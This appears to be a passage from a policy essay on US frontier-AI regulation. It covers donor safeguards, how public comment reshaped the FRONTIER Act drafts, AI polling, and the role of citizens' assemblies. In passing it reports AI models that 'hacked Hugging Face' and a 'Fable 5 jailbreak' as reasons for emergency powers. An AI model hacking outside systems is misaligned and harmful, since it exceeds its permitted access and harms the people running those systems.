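Congress cannot ban independent election spending, which the Supreme Court treats as protected speech. It already bars federal contractors from donating to candidates and parties, but their executives may give their own money, so this rule would not have stopped Brockman from donating. A 2010 SEC rule goes further and prohibits an investment adviser from earning fees from a public pension fund for two years after the firm or its senior staff donate more than a small amount to an official who helps choose the fund's advisers.

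A safety regulator cannot stop overseeing a developer for two years, but political donations could still trigger other safeguards. If a developer or its executives had recently given a large sum to the president's campaign or an allied group, the agency could be required to publish every contact between that developer and political officials while a case was open. The agency's inspector general could also review any decision not to act on a warning about the developer's models.

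## How the public can take part in choosing the rules

Publishing a donor's contacts with officials can expose favouritism once a regulator is at work, but the public can also influence the rules earlier, while legislators are writing them. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, two founders of the economic study of politics, argued that people agree more easily on a general rule than on a single decision, because they cannot tell whether the rule will help or hurt them later.

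In the spring of 2026, nobody knew which company would be the first to have a model recalled. If the public had helped decide then how much evidence the government needs for a recall, nobody could have aimed the rule at Anthropic. After 12 June, almost any opinion about recalls was also an opinion about Anthropic. Even before a recall, there are so few developers that their lobbyists can guess which of them a rule will affect. But an ordinary person usually has less at stake than a developer, its rival or a politician who takes money from either.

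Public participation could also force officials to explain their decisions. Suppose a panel of citizens had recommended, after open hearings, that the government should block a model only if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 5%. A Commerce Secretary who blocked a critic's model over a 1% risk would have to justify using a lower limit. A developer whose model exceeded the 5% limit would find it harder to dismiss the rule as the work of its political enemies.

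### Who takes part and what they can change

A poll questions a random sample of people, who answer within minutes, usually without preparation. The results can alarm politicians, but nobody has to act on them. Anyone may comment in a consultation, but most who do are organisations with a stake in the result. The effect their comments can have depends on who runs the consultation.

A federal agency that writes a binding rule normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and answer the significant ones, and a court can cancel the rule if the agency does not. The FRONTIER Act would put three sets of rules through this process within 180 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. They cover the minimum content of developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of evaluators, and how much a developer must change a model before it counts as new. Neither Congress nor the president has to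 follow such a process. Members of Congress can completely rewrite a bill after a debate, or ignore everything they heard.

Agencies must answer comments, but the commenters do not necessarily represent the public. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) studied about 1,700 comments on 40 federal rules and found that agencies tended to change rules in the direction businesses wanted. Public support can also be faked. The Federal Communications Commission received over 22 million comments in 2017 on whether internet providers could favour some traffic, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign paid for by the broadband industry produced 8.5 million of these, and one college student submitted 7.7 million.

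A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to resemble the population. They meet for several days, question experts, debate and vote on recommendations. A deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is similar but asks a random sample the same questions before and after the discussion. The change in their answers gives an idea of how public opinion would shift if people had time to study the subject. Both are nearly always advisory.

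### The House bill, drafted in public

The FRONTIER Act began as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June. In an article for Bloomberg Law, they asked for feedback, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that they set up an email address to receive it. Trahan told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that the draft was "an opening bid, not a final answer".

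Trade associations for software and technology companies supported the draft. Unions and consumer groups criticised its clause overriding some state laws. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, rejected "any attempt to tie the hands of states", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, and in November Trahan published a summary of a further revision.

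| | June draft | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | A licensed evaluator every six months, for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A yearly audit for large developers, plus a licensed evaluator for the very largest | The government could assign evaluators |
| State laws | No state rules on how companies develop AI models, for three years | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports, with no expiry date | States may be stricter than the federal law |
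| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | Wider reporting duties |
| AI that helps build its successors | No specific duty | No specific duty | Disclosure and audits |

The change to the clause on state laws has the clearest link to public comment. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft because the clause would have stopped states from passing even mild transparency rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI* credits the group's criticism for the narrower July clause, which the group then endorsed. The group's public change of position and the direction of the edit support that account, although sponsors like to claim that they listen. Shuler, 203 state legislators and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had objected to the same clause, so it is impossible to say whose objection counted most.

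The July version of the clause was only partly a concession, because it covers fewer subjects than the June version but is permanent. The June version would have lapsed in December 2029, a date Trahan had defended as a way to make Congress revisit the question. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that nothing in the bill ties the clause to the federal duties, so the ban on state rules would remain even if a court struck down the transparency rules.

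The causes of the other changes are harder to find. Daniel Parshall, who wrote that post, had complained that the June draft exempted a well-funded laboratory with no revenue. The July bill fixed this, but Parshall had published the complaint only two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, so either somebody else had raised the problem earlier or the sponsors noticed it themselves. The emergency power to block a model, which was not in the June draft, probably came more from events between the two versions, when the government switched off Fable 5 and OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

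Trahan's office reports that feedback helped sharpen the auditing rules, but it doesn't name who asked for each change. The rules became looser for some companies. A developer that earns $700 million and spends $1 billion a year on AI would have needed a licensed evaluator twice a year under the June draft, but would need only one audit a year under the July bill, from an auditor it chooses.

Several provisions disappeared in July, including whistleblower protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises this omission in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The reason may be procedural, as the full draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors divided it into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte has also sponsored a whistleblower bill.

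The FRONTIER Act omits the part of the June draft most relevant to political favouritism, an omission that attracted less attention. The draft would have ordered a study of how the government pressures AI companies over content and expression, with proposals for legal remedies, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The Commerce Department would have conducted the study, which was a weakness because the department had itself just taken a company's models off the market.

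Voters probably had more influence on the November revision than commenters did. Trahan released her summary 16 days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Critics had been asking since June for a law that let states be stricter, but the election meant Trahan no longer needed Republican votes in the House to pass one. Lieu, who was about to join the House Democratic leadership, had announced on 9 November that he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further, according to Broadband Breakfast.

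Congress could make it easier to trace who influences a bill. House members do not have to publish the comments they receive, so outsiders can compare drafts but usually cannot see who asked for what. A bill's sponsor could publish every submission, with a short note on why each major request succeeded or failed. Readers could then see if a threshold moved a week after a developer asked for it.

The June executive order left even less of a record. The president did not have to publish a draft or invite comments. He called off the first planned signing, reportedly after a private objection. With no official record of that objection, the public could not compare it with the order he eventually signed. The agencies then also wrote the review framework in secret. The House process was messy and favoured organised groups, but a small consumer organisation could at least see what it was objecting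 to.

### What polls can tell legislators

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. Hendrix cites an early 2026 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center in which 65% of respondents, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Pew Research Center results published in 2025, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

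Some poll questions include a trade-off. In 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether they preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or developing AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Respondents chose the rules over speed by 80% to 9%. The question did not specify which rules, how much slower, or who would enforce them. The NBC exit poll of November 2026 combined AI with data centres, so it counted voters who were angry about electricity bills together with voters who feared biological weapons.

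The wording of a poll question can greatly change the result. For decades the General Social Survey, an American poll, has found that far more people think the country spends too little on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare". Describing an AI law as "safety testing before release" would probably get different answers from describing the same law as "government permission to publish software".

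A majority for more regulation can also exist without a majority for any particular kind. Suppose voters split into three groups over how to control frontier models:

- 35% want licensing most, then independent audits, then liability lawsuits.
- 33% distrust officials. They want audits most, then lawsuits, then licensing.
- 32% distrust auditors whom companies pay. They want lawsuits most, then licensing, then audits.

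Voters' preferences among regulatory designs could form a cycle. In head-to-head votes, for example, licensing might beat audits by 67 to 33, audits might beat lawsuits by 68 to 32, and lawsuits might beat licensing by 65 to 35. Whichever design Congress chose, about two thirds of voters would prefer a different one. A politician who wanted licensing could get it by holding the vote between audits and lawsuits first, then putting the winner, audits, against licensing. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. Real opinion on AI may not form one, but a poll that asks only about "more regulation" can't rule it out.

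The same Pew research found that 62% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. At least a fifth of the public must therefore both fear too little regulation and lack confidence in the government to do it effectively. Their support for a law might depend heavily on its safeguards, but they can't specify any in a poll.

### What happened when citizens deliberated about AI

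Taiwan's exercise had the closest connection to a law. In early 2024, fraudsters were advertising online with faked videos of celebrities. The Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers. Fewer than 2,000 people volunteered, and the ministry chose about 450 whose makeup matched the population's. In March they met online in software-moderated groups of about ten, using a platform from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. They discussed how AI could protect the integrity of information and what platforms should have to do about fraud. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, reports that more than 85% supported the main measures.

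In July 2024 Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large advertising platforms to verify who is paying for an advertisement. A platform that leaves a fraudulent advertisement online can become liable for victims' losses. In 2025 Taiwan fined Meta under the law. The government had already wanted to act against fraud, so the citizens' assembly probably made the law easier to pass rather than causing it. A few foreign companies carried most of the advertising, so the assembly's members knew roughly whom the rules would affect. The uncertainty that Buchanan and Tullock relied on was therefore largely missing, though the members had no obvious reason to favour one platform over another.

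Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, while it chaired meetings of the EU's governments. Sixty people, chosen by lot, met over three weekends between February and April and wrote a vision for AI in Europe. Their recommendations covered broad topics such as education, transparency and human responsibility. The European Parliament had approved the AI Act in March, before the panel finished, so the members could at best influence how officials applied it, and there is little sign that they did.

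Companies have also organised public consultations. In 2023 Meta paid for a deliberative poll on AI chatbots, which Stanford's laboratory ran with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read balanced briefing material, discussed it in small groups and questioned experts. They largely accepted chatbots behaving like humans or remembering past conversations, provided that users knew about it. The forum was large and carefully run, but it covered only the design of products and left out whether Meta should need anyone's approval to release them.

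In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants could add statements and vote on one another's, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The resulting principles overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained a small model on the public's principles, and in tests it was less biased on nine social characteristics than a model trained on Anthropic's principles. The project changed no law, and Anthropic alone decided how to use the results.

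Only Taiwan's assembly contributed fairly directly to legislation. The Taiwanese ministry asked a narrow question just before legislators took up the subject, while Belgium asked a broad one after the main vote. Two cases are too few to prove that timing made the difference, and Taiwan is also a smaller country with a minister who had promoted such methods for years.

### Objections to citizens' assemblies

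Most people know little about frontier models, and a few weekends will not teach them how to test one. That rules out having an assembly design the tests, but it is a weaker objection to having one decide which risks are worth taking. In the late 1990s, Texas electricity companies ran eight deliberative polls with their customers. The share willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84% after discussing the costs. Customers could decide what renewable power was worth to them without knowing how to generate it. In 1999 the state required more of it, and engineers decided how to supply it.

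The organisers of a citizens' assembly have a lot of power, because they choose the questions, the briefing material and the experts. An administration that wanted to hurt one developer could ask an assembly how to deal with "companies that put their own terms above national security". Opponents could review the material in advance, and a lottery could choose the members, but whoever sets the agenda would still have an advantage. The German-speaking region of Belgium partly addressed this problem in 2019 by creating a permanent council of 24 citizens, who serve for 18 months and choose the subjects for later assemblies. An American version could give that role to former assembly members, so that neither the Commerce Department nor the developers would set the agenda.

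Lotteries can also produce an unrepresentative group, because people can decline. In Taiwan, about one in a hundred people who received the text message volunteered. Organisers can correct for age, sex and region, but the volunteers probably still had more time and more interest in technology than those who didn't volunteer. Paying members properly and covering childcare reduces the problem. Making participation compulsory, as with jury service, would reduce it further, but legislatures are unlikely to do that for a discussion of AI.

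Politicians often ignore what citizens' assemblies recommend. The 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate made 149 proposals in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter" but rejected three immediately, and the government weakened others. Members later gave the government an average grade of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. An assembly could even help an official who plays favourites, because the official could quote it when it agrees and ignore it otherwise. In the Belgian region, politicians must publicly explain why they reject a recommendation. Congress could impose the same duty on the Under Secretary for AI Security.

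Some recommendations fail in referendums. In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 randomly chosen citizens to design a new voting system, partly because politicians have an interest in the rules that elect them. In a referendum the next year, 57.7% of voters supported their proposal, but the government had required 60%.

A slow assembly is a more serious problem for AI than for voting systems. British Columbia's took almost a year, in which a developer might release several models. But Taiwan went from an assembly to a law in about four months. Public views on how much risk to tolerate, or whether a judge should approve a long ban, also change more slowly than the models do. An assembly will always be too slow to respond to events such as the Fable 5 jailbreak, so its members can only decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency.

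Some of the evidence about dangerous models is secret. Randomly chosen Americans already hear secret evidence on federal grand juries, groups of 16 to 23 citizens who decide whether to bring criminal charges. These juries meet in private and have handled espionage cases. Showing an assembly classified test results would probably require security vetting, which would exclude some people and give the government a say in who takes part. It is usually better not to give an assembly secret evidence. It can decide how long a review may take, or what the government must publish afterwards, without seeing the test questions.

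### Questions for the public and questions for experts

Experts have no special authority on how much danger is acceptable. A biologist can estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a pathogen, but that estimate doesn't determine how many jobs or medical discoveries the country should give up to halve the chance. The FRONTIER Act leaves much of this judgement to the Under Secretary, who would set minimum requirements for weighing a model's benefits against its risks. An assembly could advise on which benefits count and whether 50 deaths is the right threshold for a catastrophe. It could also say how many safe models it would accept delaying wrongly to stop one dangerous model.

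The public can also help choose who should decide. A citizens' assembly could compare letting the Commerce Secretary act alone with requiring a judge to rule first, and hear from people who expect each approach to fail. Members who supported different presidents would have good reason to look for a design they could accept under either. Politicians rarely do this, because the party in power tends to like executive discretion more than the opposition does.

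The public should have a say on what is off limits to the regulator, but not the final word, because a majority can support overreach. In 2023 Pew found that 55% of Americans wanted the government to restrict false information online even if that limited freedom of information. A citizens' assembly might therefore ask the regulator to police misinformation, and an administration could use that power against its critics. The First Amendment would still apply, so organisers should tell members at the start which recommendations no legislature could lawfully adopt.

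Experts should design the tests. They have to decide how testers should try to defeat a model's safeguards, how many attempts are enough, and when a benchmark has become too easy. A public vote on these details would add nothing, but the public can still ask the experts to disclose their financial ties and explain why they chose the passing score.

Choosing which organisations get early access to a powerful model requires both technical knowledge of who can use it to fix software and a judgement about whether hospitals should come before banks. A citizens' assembly could rank the kinds of organisation, and officials could then apply the published ranking to applicants. An administration would have to depart from that ranking to put a political ally ahead of a hospital.

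The FRONTIER Act's 180 days for writing rules would leave enough time to consult a panel. The Under Secretary could convene it in the first three months, publish its advice with the draft rules, and respond to that advice along with the other comments. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law on outside groups that advise the government, would probably apply. It generally requires open meetings, public records and a balanced membership. The panel could not stop the president from firing the official who took its advice, but its recommendations would already be public if a successor tried to change the rules.
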